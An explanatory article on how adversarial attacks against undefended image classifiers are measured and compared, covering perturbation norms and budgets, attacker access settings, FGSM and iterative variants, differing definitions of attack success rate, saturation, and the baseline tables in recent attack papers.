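# How adversarial attacks on undefended image classifiers are compared

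## Attacks on undefended image classifiers and the claims made for them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For more than a decade, researchers have known how to alter a picture so slightly that a person would still label it correctly but the classifier gets it wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for making one is called an attack. In their survey *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) counted 164 attacks on classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot read. People who propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, and they usually test it on undefended classifiers, which are networks trained in the ordinary way, with nothing added to make them resist attacks.

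### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An image from ImageNet, a larger standard set with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which most researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

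From this list the network computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $Z(x)$ into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People often read these scores as the classifier's confidence in each class. The label is the class with the highest score, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order of the logits. An attacker therefore only needs to raise the logit of one wrong class above that of the correct class.

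Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the definition formally. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, a perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes the rules allow. Experimenters choose $\Delta$ small enough that the true label should stay the same. Without that second condition the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and call it a success.

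An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The difficulty depends on the label, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported targeted results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. Targeted attacks can also produce more interesting errors. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) pointed out that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The paper therefore introduced an attack that targets the class the network rated least likely, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

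### How large a change is

Researchers measure the perturbation with a norm, a rule that boils a list of changes down to one size. Four are in common use:

- ℓ0 is the number of values that change at all (some authors count whole pixels instead).
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

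The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. Under ℓ∞, it limits how far each colour value of each pixel can move, and the attacker may change all of them at once. With ε = 8/255, each value may move by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full scale, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. With ε = 16/255, the limit is about 6% and the range is 104 to 136.

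Readers need to check the scale of the perturbation budget, ε, before comparing two papers. Kurakin and his co-authors state ε in pixel steps, so their ε = 16 is 16/255 on the more common 0-to-1 scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.007 for a well-known demonstration on ImageNet. That value matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image only after the network converted the pixel values to its own scale.

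Budgets under different norms are not directly comparable either. On the leaderboards of Croce and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker could change a single value by half its full range within the ℓ2 budget, which would far exceed the ℓ∞ budget. A success rate under one norm is therefore weak evidence of the success rate under the other.

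Perturbations can differ greatly even under the same norm and budget. With an ℓ1 budget of 20, an attacker can turn 20 colour values from fully off to fully on, or change about 637 values by 8/255 each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three ℓ1 attacks with a cap on the change to any one value. In all 18 combinations of attack, undefended model and dataset, some cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. So the attacks could mostly succeed without the large, concentrated changes they normally make.

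The usual budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues set 4/255 for ImageNet. Papers on transfer attacks, which are harder to carry out, commonly allow 16/255. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) is typical, with 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. The 16/255 budget goes back at least to 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues made it their maximum because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

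### What the attacker can see

An attack also presupposes some access to the victim, the model it is meant to fool.

| Access | What the victim reveals | How the attacker proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the parameters | Computes gradients and follows them |
| Score-based queries | The scores for each image sent in | Estimates gradients from how the scores move, or tries random changes and keeps the useful ones |
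| Decision-based queries | Only the label | Often starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original |
| Transfer | Nothing | Computes the example on another model, the surrogate, and tries it on the victim |

The last three are called black-box attacks. Transfer is possible because networks with different designs and training data often make the same mistake on the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues stressed early on.

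In practice, the distinctions are less clear. Suya and colleagues add a setting where a service returns scores for only its top few classes, and they describe hybrid attacks, where the attacker prepares a perturbation on a surrogate and refines it with queries. Queries may also be limited, since services cap their rate and charge for them, and a burst of near-identical images may look suspicious. An attack that needs 500 queries therefore poses a different threat from one that needs 50,000, even if both always succeed.

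### The gradient sign method, once and repeated

Most later gradient-based attacks build on an idea from 2014. To train a network, engineers adjust its parameters so as to lower a loss $J$, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A white-box attacker does the reverse: the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker changes the picture so as to raise the loss. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the picture shows, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

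$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack requires only one gradient computation. For a targeted attack, $y$ is the desired wrong label and the plus sign becomes a minus, because the attacker wants to lower the loss for that label.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, to explain why such tiny changes matter. If the attacker moves each of $n$ input values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This rise grows with $n$, even though no single value changes by more than ε. For an ImageNet picture at ε = 8/255, the rise is about 4,700 times $m$. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because the increases and decreases it causes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that real networks are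 close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to work.

They are not exactly linear, though, and a gradient computed at the original picture becomes a poorer guide the further the attacker moves. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}$$

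Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Clipping moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and keeps it between 0 and 255. They used α = 1, with 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16. They named this the basic iterative method, and many later papers call it I-FGSM.

A second paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), measured the gain from repetition on an undefended network, Inception v3. FGSM caused errors on roughly 63% to 69% of ImageNet pictures across budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 32. At ε = 16, the basic iterative method cut accuracy from 78.3% to 25.9%, and the iterated attack aimed at the least likely class cut it to 0.7%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested another undefended network, ResNet-50, at the same budget, and reported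 49.2% success for FGSM and 99.6% for the basic iterative method (I-FGSM). Both papers found that repetition helps, but the sizes of their gains can't be compared directly because the networks, pictures and step sizes all differ.

I-FGSM is stronger than FGSM for a white-box attacker, but it was weaker in a transfer test by Wang and colleagues, who made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on other undefended networks. FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of pictures, and I-FGSM on 36.5%. On Inception v3 the figures were 32.8% and 17.7%. The common explanation is that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate, in this case ResNet-50.

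### Why the tests use undefended models

One reason is that most people probably run undefended models. Direct counts are hard to find, but there are clear incentives to leave a model undefended. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the defended ones were, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the dataset and budget. (About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one; exact matches alone give 4 to 14 points.) A company that does not expect an attack has no reason to accept that loss. Many companies may also not have thought about defences. In Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), most practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems,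 though that evidence is old and concerns readiness in general rather than image classifiers.

Undefended classifiers are also convenient. Anyone can download an ordinary ResNet-50 and start, without the extra computation of adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks throughout training and teach the network to withstand them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a non-robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate in the "common single-surrogate setting".

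Undefended image classifiers offer almost no resistance to white-box attacks. RobustBench's public leaderboard includes one for reference, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. It labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, at ε = 8/255. No new attack can lower that accuracy further. Researchers call this saturation, and it makes the success rate alone useless for ranking strong white-box attacks.

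Papers therefore make claims about other measures, such as the size of the perturbation, the number of queries or the computing time. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that their attacks needed less total distortion than earlier ones "in every case" on ordinary models. Success rates can still rise for transfer attacks, as the figures for VGG-16 and Inception v3 show, and for white-box attacks at some perturbation budgets. At their ℓ1 budget of 20, Shirian and colleagues fooled undefended ImageNet models between 63.5% and 89.7% of the time with the uncapped attacks.

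### The usual claim, and what it leaves open

Most claims of superiority have the form "attack A beats attack B by x points on models M at budget ε." *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), for instance, uses 12 victim models as M, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as surrogates, and 5,000 test images that were correctly classified before any attack.

The margin may be small and may depend on the setting. *Season* (2026) measures how a refinement to existing transfer attacks changes their average success over eight victims. With one surrogate at ε = 8/255, the refinement raised average success by 1.7 points when added to MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that carries momentum from earlier gradients. With another surrogate at ε = 16/255, it lowered it by 0.6 points when added to DI-FGSM, which randomly transforms the picture before computing each gradient. In a third setting, the gain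 was 0.2 points, or about 16 more successes in 8,192 attempts (1,024 pictures against each of eight victims).

The one-sentence claim leaves a good deal unsaid:

- Whether the x points are a share of all test pictures or only of those the model labelled correctly beforehand.
- Whose code ran attack B, and with what settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, found that implementations of the same attack can give very different results.
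- How much computing each attack received. Equal numbers of steps do not settle this, because one step may take several passes through the network.
- Whether B had the same information as A. Suya and colleagues overturned one published claim by giving the older attack access to surrogate models.
- Whether A would still lead at another budget, from another surrogate or with a targeted goal.
- Whether x is larger than the difference between two runs of the same attack with different random choices.
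- Whether B was a strong opponent in the first place. When Wang and colleagues put transfer attacks through a common test, some newer methods failed to beat established ones.
- Whether the result extends beyond M, to other undefended architectures or to defended models.

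## How attack success is measured

The attack success rate (ASR) at a budget ε is the share of test images that an attack makes the classifier misclassify with a perturbation no larger than ε. Researchers disagree on which images to count, and this choice alone can nearly double the reported rate.

### Which images go into the count

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 1,000 images. The classifier mislabels 240 of them before the attack, and the attack causes it to mislabel 152 of the other 760. The classifier is now wrong on 392 images, or 39.2% of the total. But the attack caused only 152 of those errors, which is 20% of the images the classifier originally labeled correctly. Papers report both kinds of figure as the "attack success rate".

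The first figure divides by all $N$ test images. Wang and colleagues define the rate this way in their comparison of transfer attacks:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

Here $C$ gives the victim's label for a picture, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For untargeted attacks, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divided instead by the $M$ clean-correct images, which the victim labels correctly before any attack:

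$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

For targeted attacks, they went back to dividing by all $N$. This has little effect on the measured success rate, because a victim model rarely gives an unaltered image the wrong label the attacker chose.

Other researchers keep only the images that every model in the comparison labels correctly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 5,000 such images from ImageNet for its ten main victims. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) filters with seven models and keeps 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images. This removes clean errors for all victims, so both formulas give the same result. However, the weakest model determines which images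 remain. These are the easy ones, and success rates on them are probably lower than on an ordinary sample. Adding a victim later also means filtering again, which changes the test set. Li and colleagues therefore report the victims' accuracy under attack rather than a success rate.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) calculates the success rate over all adversarial examples, but only after checking that the models label almost every clean image correctly, so the choice of denominator hardly affects the rate.

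When two attacks are compared on one victim model and one set of images, the choice of denominator changes the margin between them but not which one wins. If one attack flips 152 of the 760 clean-correct images and another flips 190, the second leads by 3.8 points on all images (43.0% against 39.2%) and by 5 points on the clean-correct ones (25% against 20%). When results are averaged over several victims, the denominator can also change which attack wins. In the following invented example, attack A wins on clean-correct images and attack B wins on all images, although both averages use the same predictions.

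| | Victim P (100% clean accuracy) | Victim Q (50% clean accuracy) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, clean-correct images | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Attack B, clean-correct images | 40% | 46% | 43% |
| Attack A, all images | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Attack B, all images | 40% | 73% | 56.5% |

### Robust accuracy

People who build defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the victim still labels correctly under attack. It equals $1 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}}$. If every image misclassified before the attack stays misclassified, it also equals the clean accuracy times $1 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}}$. In the example with 1,000 images, robust accuracy is 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608, or 608 images.

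A reader who has both the clean and the robust accuracy can calculate the success rate on all images or only on those the model classified correctly before the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports both accuracies for several adversarially trained models. One, a ResNetRS152, labels 67.58% of clean images correctly. Under PGD-20, which is 20 steps of an attack closely related to I-FGSM, its accuracy falls to 53.48% at the smallest of five budgets and to 12.54% at the largest. At the smallest budget, the success rate is 46.5% on all images but only 20.9% on those classified correctly before the attack. At the largest, the two rates are 87.5% and 81.4%. Clean errors inflate the rate on all images most when the attack is weak, since a strong attack would have caused the model to misclassify most of those images anyway.

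### Clean errors in a published table

One column in the results of Wang and colleagues probably consists mostly of clean errors. Their transfer tests, on 1,000 images and usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, also included five defences. One of these, which they label AT, is an adversarially trained model. Its column barely moves from one attack to the next:

| Attack | Inception v3 (undefended) | AT (defended) |
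|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 39.7% |
| FGSM | 32.8% | 40.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3% | 41.9% |

VMI-FGSM refines MI-FGSM by also using gradients from points around the current image. It fools Inception v3 more than three times as often as I-FGSM does, but its success rate on the defended model is only 2.2 points higher. It would also be odd for I-FGSM to fool a defended model twice as often as an undefended one.

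For the AT model, Wang and colleagues cite *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which describes two ImageNet models trained with its method. The model trained to resist perturbations of 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 60.90%, so it misclassifies 39.1% of images without any attack, which is almost exactly the lowest success rate in the column. The model trained at 4/255 misclassifies 44.55% without any attack. That is higher than most of the success rates in the column, so this model is a poor match.

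The targeted results support the same conclusion. A clean error does not help a targeted attack, because the wrong label is almost never the chosen one. In the targeted tests, the figures in the AT column drop to between 0.0% and 0.3% for every attack except OPS, which reaches 45.2%. This evidence is weaker because targeted attacks transfer less well in any case.

The match is still an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not say which of the two models they used, and the clean error on their 1,000 images may differ from the one that Wong and colleagues measured. One attack in the column scores 38.4%, slightly below the supposed floor of about 39.1%. If the clean error is about 39.1%, the success rates on clean-correct images would be roughly 1% for I-FGSM, 2.5% for MI-FGSM and 4.6% for VMI-FGSM. GRA, one of the strongest gradient-based attacks in the column, would come to about 17%,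 although its reported rate of 49.7% is only about a quarter higher than I-FGSM's.

Clean errors can inflate the success rates in the undefended columns much less. I-FGSM's success rate on ViT, an undefended vision transformer, is 7.5% with clean errors included, so ViT's clean error is unlikely to be much higher than that.

### Success at every budget

A success rate applies to only one perturbation budget ε, so researchers plot success against ε to show how it changes. Let $d_x$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found for image $x$. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images with $d_x \leq \varepsilon$. An image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack has $d_x = 0$, so a curve over all images starts at the clean error. Cinà and colleagues instead plot robust accuracy, which is one minus this success rate, so their curve starts at the clean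 accuracy and falls as ε grows.

The median perturbation size is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images, so a smaller median means a stronger attack. Unlike the mean, the median does not depend on how large the perturbations for the hardest images are.

Two attacks can trade places along the curve. Suppose attacks A and B have these success rates on the same clean-correct images:

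| Budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Attack B | 15% | 40% | 75% | 95% |

A leads by 15 points at 1/255 and B leads by 15 points at 8/255, so a test at only one of these sizes can favor either attack. The median has the same limitation because it compares the curves only where they cross the 50% line. By that measure A is ahead, with a median of 2/255 against about 2.6/255 for B.

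After testing 15 attacks on 16 models in 2019, Dong and colleagues argued that researchers should publish whole curves across perturbation budgets, because a comparison at one setting cannot establish that one method is better. For example, they compared TRADES and PGD-AT, two defences based on adversarial training. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues also plotted results against the number of iterations or queries to show how quickly an attack reaches its result.

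In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the perturbation budget. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ2 norm, MI-FGSM had the higher success rate at smaller budgets and I-FGSM at larger ones, with their curves crossing near 100% success. Two careful studies could therefore report opposite winners if they tested at different budgets. Wu and colleagues also reviewed the comparisons in 24 earlier attack papers. All 24 compared attacks at one or a few chosen points, and twelve also drew curves, but none condensed a curve into a number.

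Wu and colleagues proposed the area under the curve as that number. They split a range of budgets into equal parts, let each attack use its best settings in each part, and measured the area under the resulting curve. They chose settings separately for each part because a real attacker would tune the attack to the budget.

Measuring the area under the curve avoids choosing a single budget, but still requires an arbitrary choice of range. In the example above, if straight lines join the points and both curves start at zero, attack A has the higher average success from 0 to 4/255 (43.8% against 37.5%), but attack B has the higher average from 0 to 8/255 (61.3% against 59.4%). A range can therefore favour one attack, as a single budget can, though the margins are usually smaller. Cinà and colleagues later based their optimality score on a similar area.

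The two older studies do not show which attack is strongest now, because Dong and colleagues tested no attacks newer than 2019, and Wu and colleagues tested none newer than 2020. But their point about crossing curves does not depend on which attacks they tested, and single-budget tables are still common. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested every attack at 16/255.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

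A fixed-budget attack, such as I-FGSM, searches for any perturbation within a preset size limit ε that causes a misclassification. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes one. Researchers usually report a success rate for fixed-budget attacks and a mean or median perturbation size for minimum-norm attacks. Cinà and colleagues point out that these two measures can't be compared directly.

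For a fixed-budget attack, the median perturbation size doesn't show how small a perturbation would have caused a misclassification. FGSM, for example, always uses the full budget, so at ε = 8/255 its perturbations have a size of 8/255, even on images that would have been misclassified at 1/255. The median would therefore also be 8/255.

Converting minimum-norm results into success rates at fixed budgets is easier than the reverse. A minimum-norm attack yields one distance per image, so a single run gives the entire curve of success rate against the budget ε. The researcher counts how many distances fall within each ε. Dong and colleagues treat a larger perturbation as a failure at that budget.

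To get a curve from a fixed-budget attack, researchers run a line search over ε, which means trying the attack at several budgets to find the smallest one that works for each image. Dong and colleagues used a binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. For an image with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, the search might go like this:

1. The attack succeeds at 8/255, so the answer is 8/255 or less.
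2. It fails at 4/255, so the answer is 5/255 or more.
3. It succeeds at 6/255.
4. It fails at 5/255, so $d_x$ is 6/255.

Once every image has a $d_x$, the researcher can plot a curve and compute a median for each kind of attack, and compare the attacks at any budget.

The binary search assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. That would be true of a perfect attack, since any perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a large one. Real attacks, however, can fail at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one, for instance when a single large step overshoots the region where the label is wrong. In the ImageNet tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the success rate of FGSM, a single-step attack, barely changed with the budget. If an attack fails at 8/255 but would have succeeded at 3/255, the binary search moves on to larger budgets and misses the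 smaller one. Testing every budget on a grid avoids this error but takes 16 runs here instead of four.

A fixed-budget attack that gets four attempts per image uses four times the computation of a single run, so a fair comparison should give a minimum-norm attack the same total computation. A step size tuned for a budget of 8/255 may also work poorly at 1/255. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by setting the step size of I-FGSM to the budget ε divided by the number of steps.

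### Which errors count

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, so Ozbulak and colleagues examined which wrong labels these attacks produce on ImageNet. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on seven undefended models, from the old AlexNet to two vision transformers, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that also fooled a model other than the one they were computed on.

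In 71.1% of cases, the new label was already among the victim model's top five predictions for the original image, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The top prediction was the correct label, so the top five included only four wrong classes, and a label drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes would be among them 0.4% of the time.

Most wrong labels also named the same kind of animal as the correct label. The last column below shows how often a randomly drawn wrong label would do so.

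| Source picture | Classes of that kind | Errors that stayed within the kind | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

These errors occurred even though Ozbulak and colleagues gave PGD a budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255, to get many examples that transfer. Whether a near miss matters depends on how the classifier is used. They contrast confusing two brown dog breeds with misreading a road sign and causing an accident.

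The finding mainly makes a high untargeted success rate weaker evidence of a strong attack. If an attack with a 90% success rate followed the same pattern, only about 26% of all pictures would receive a label outside the victim model's original top five. But Ozbulak and colleagues saw similar trends for both attacks, so their data give no reason to think that counting labels within the top five as successes favours one attack over another.

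A stricter definition of success can change the ranking of attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, three attacks that transform the picture before computing gradients had similar success rates on Inception v3 when any wrong label counted: 94.2% for DeCoWA, 90.8% for BSR and 90.7% for L2T. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, L2T moved from last of the three to first, with 79.4% against 15.3% for DeCoWA and 15.1% for BSR. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10, so the goal was not the only difference between the two sets of figures.

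Attack success also depends on the form in which the picture reaches the victim model. Many models resize and crop their input, but Li and colleagues found that earlier researchers often skipped this step. Restoring it raised the victims' average accuracy against I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples in an ordinary image format before testing them, because an attacker will often have to store the picture as a file. Saving rounds every colour value to a whole number, which can undo very small changes.

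### Saturation

Saturation, in which nearly all attacks reach almost 100% success, affects some query attacks as well as white-box ones. Dong and colleagues found that six attacks each reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% at 8/255. Three were white-box attacks: I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack. The other three, NATTACK, SPSA and NES, used only the model's output scores and were limited to 20,000 queries. The same six attacks gave very different results on PGD-AT, an adversarially trained model.

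| Attack | Accuracy of undefended ResNet-56 at 8/255 | Median perturbation on ResNet-56 | Accuracy of PGD-AT at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.002 | 48.3% |
| NATTACK | 0.0% | 0.002 | 48.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.003 | 50.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.003 | 56.5% |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 0.003 | 61.1% |
| NES | 0.0% | 0.004 | 65.5% |

A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is 8 to 16 times the median perturbation these attacks need on the undefended model, which makes the test far too easy. Only plain FGSM did not fully succeed, leaving the model with 21.6% accuracy.

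The medians on the undefended classifier separate the six attacks slightly and, apart from ties, rank them in the same order as on the defended model. The success rate at 8/255 could not have shown this agreement. It is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one pair of models and the medians have only one significant digit.

The best and worst medians also differ by only about half a colour step (one step is about 0.004), and rounding the pictures for storage could erase much of that gap. A smaller median on an undefended CIFAR-10 model may therefore show that an attack searches better without giving an attacker any usable advantage.

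Attacks that all succeed almost every time on one model can differ widely when transferred to another. Wang and colleagues compared 27 gradient-based attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On ResNet-50 itself, every attack except FGSM succeeded on 95.5% to 100% of images. On Inception v3, the same 26 attacks ranged from 17.7% (I-FGSM) to 91.4% (MEF). On ResNet-50, I-FGSM had scored 99.6% and MEF 99.3%, a difference of three images out of 1,000, which is too small to rank the two attacks.

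Researchers can compare white-box attacks on the undefended model itself by lowering the perturbation budget until the success rates differ. On the ResNet-56 of Dong and colleagues, a budget of about 0.003 would let MI-FGSM, DeepFool and SPSA succeed on roughly half of the images. I-FGSM and NATTACK would succeed on more, and NES on fewer.

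## The comparison tables that attack authors publish

A paper that proposes an attack on image classifiers almost always includes a results table that compares the new attack with older ones on several victim models. The authors ran the experiments themselves, so the figures are first-hand. But they also chose the older attacks and their settings, the models and the perturbation budget, and they had an interest in the result.

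### The usual baselines

The choice of baselines depends mainly on what the attacker can see. These attacks recur in recent papers:

| Access | Baseline | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | PGD | A more general form of I-FGSM, usually with a random starting point |
| | APGD | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
| | AutoAttack | Two versions of APGD, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack |
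| | Carlini–Wagner | An attack that weighs a small perturbation against a wrong label |
| | FMN | A minimum-norm attack that adjusts its own budget as it searches |
| | PMA | A gradient attack on the gap between the correct class's probability and the highest other one |
| Transfer | MI-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
| | VMI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with corrections from nearby gradients |
| | PGN | An attack that looks for regions where the loss is flat |
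| | DIM (DI-FGSM) | Random resizing and padding before each gradient |
| | Admix | A second picture, from another class, mixed into the first |
| | BSR | Blocks of the picture, shuffled and rotated |
| | ILA, FIA | Attacks on the surrogate's middle layers |
| Scores | NES | A gradient estimate from the returned scores |
| | Square Attack | Random square-shaped changes |
| Labels only | Boundary Attack | A random walk along the decision boundary, where the label changes |
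| | HSJA | A gradient estimate at that boundary |
| | OPT, Sign-OPT | A search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest |
| | RayS | A similar search that flips blocks of plus and minus signs |

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a white-box attack, describes PGD and its advanced variants, such as APGD, as almost the universal benchmark. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) lists the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, one of which needs only the classifier's scores. Other attacks are designed for less common norms, such as the one in *$\sigma$-zero* (2024), which uses gradients to minimise the number of input values changed.

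### Four recent papers

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) proposes a white-box attack for an ℓ1 budget with an extra cap on each value. The attack directs the budget towards the parts of the image the classifier is most sensitive to. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) proposes LI-Boost, an addition to existing transfer attacks. At each step, LI-Boost shifts the perturbation by a few pixels in various directions and averages the gradients, so that success depends less on the perturbation's exact position.

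The other two papers propose query attacks that use only the labels the classifier returns. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an image of the target class to find a promising direction, then refines it with the search from RayS. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the kind of search that Sign-OPT performs, in a basic version (ARS-OPT) and a version that also uses surrogate models (PARS-OPT).

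| | Importance-guided ℓ1 attack | LI-Boost | GuidedRay | ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box | Transfer | Labels only, mainly targeted | Labels only, untargeted and targeted |
| Models | Ten defended | Nine undefended (including the surrogate), nine defences | Three undefended, two defended | Inception-v4, Swin and CLIP, plus defended and CIFAR-10 models |
| Images | 1,000 per ImageNet model, 6,734 to 9,368 per CIFAR model | 5,000 | 1,000 per dataset | 1,000 per dataset |
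| Budget | Mean change of 4/255 per value, with caps around 12/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | ℓ∞, 0.03 on CIFAR and 0.2 on ImageNet | Mean ℓ2 distance as the main measure |
| Effort | 50 steps | 10 steps | 500 to 5,000 queries | Up to 10,000 queries, or 20,000 if targeted |
| Baselines | APGD with two losses, PMA | 18 transfer attacks | Bounce, HSJA, Sign-OPT, Tangent Attack, RayS | 13, including HSJA, Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT |
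| Baseline code | The authors' own adaptations | TransferAttack, a public library | The authors' release | The authors' public repository |
| Runs | One restart | One figure per setting | One trial per image | One figure per setting |
| Reported gain | 2.52 to 17.70 points over the best baseline | 4.6 to 11.7 points on average, added to four gradient-based attacks | 4.3 to 11.5 points over the best baseline at 5,000 queries, undefended models | Smaller perturbations than 13 attacks for the same number of queries |

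The white-box paper tests only defended models. This is understandable because many white-box attacks reach saturation on undefended ones, but its results don't show whether the same gains would appear on undefended models.

The apparent size of a gain also depends on how authors present it. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay beats the best baseline on CIFAR-100 by 69.7% in average success over the first 5,000 queries. The averages are 16.5% and 9.7%, so the lead is 6.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 9.2 points after 500 queries, 28.0 after 3,000 and 11.5 after 5,000. Yuan and colleagues print all of these figures, but authors with room for only one column could have chosen the 28.0-point lead.

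When an attack is tried once on each of 1,000 pictures, a success rate near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of pictures alone. Chance could therefore explain GuidedRay's lead over HSJA on ImageNet after 500 queries (17.1% against 15.0%), but not the 28-point lead on CIFAR-10. A picture-by-picture comparison would be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which pictures each attack succeeded on, and a table of totals doesn't include that.

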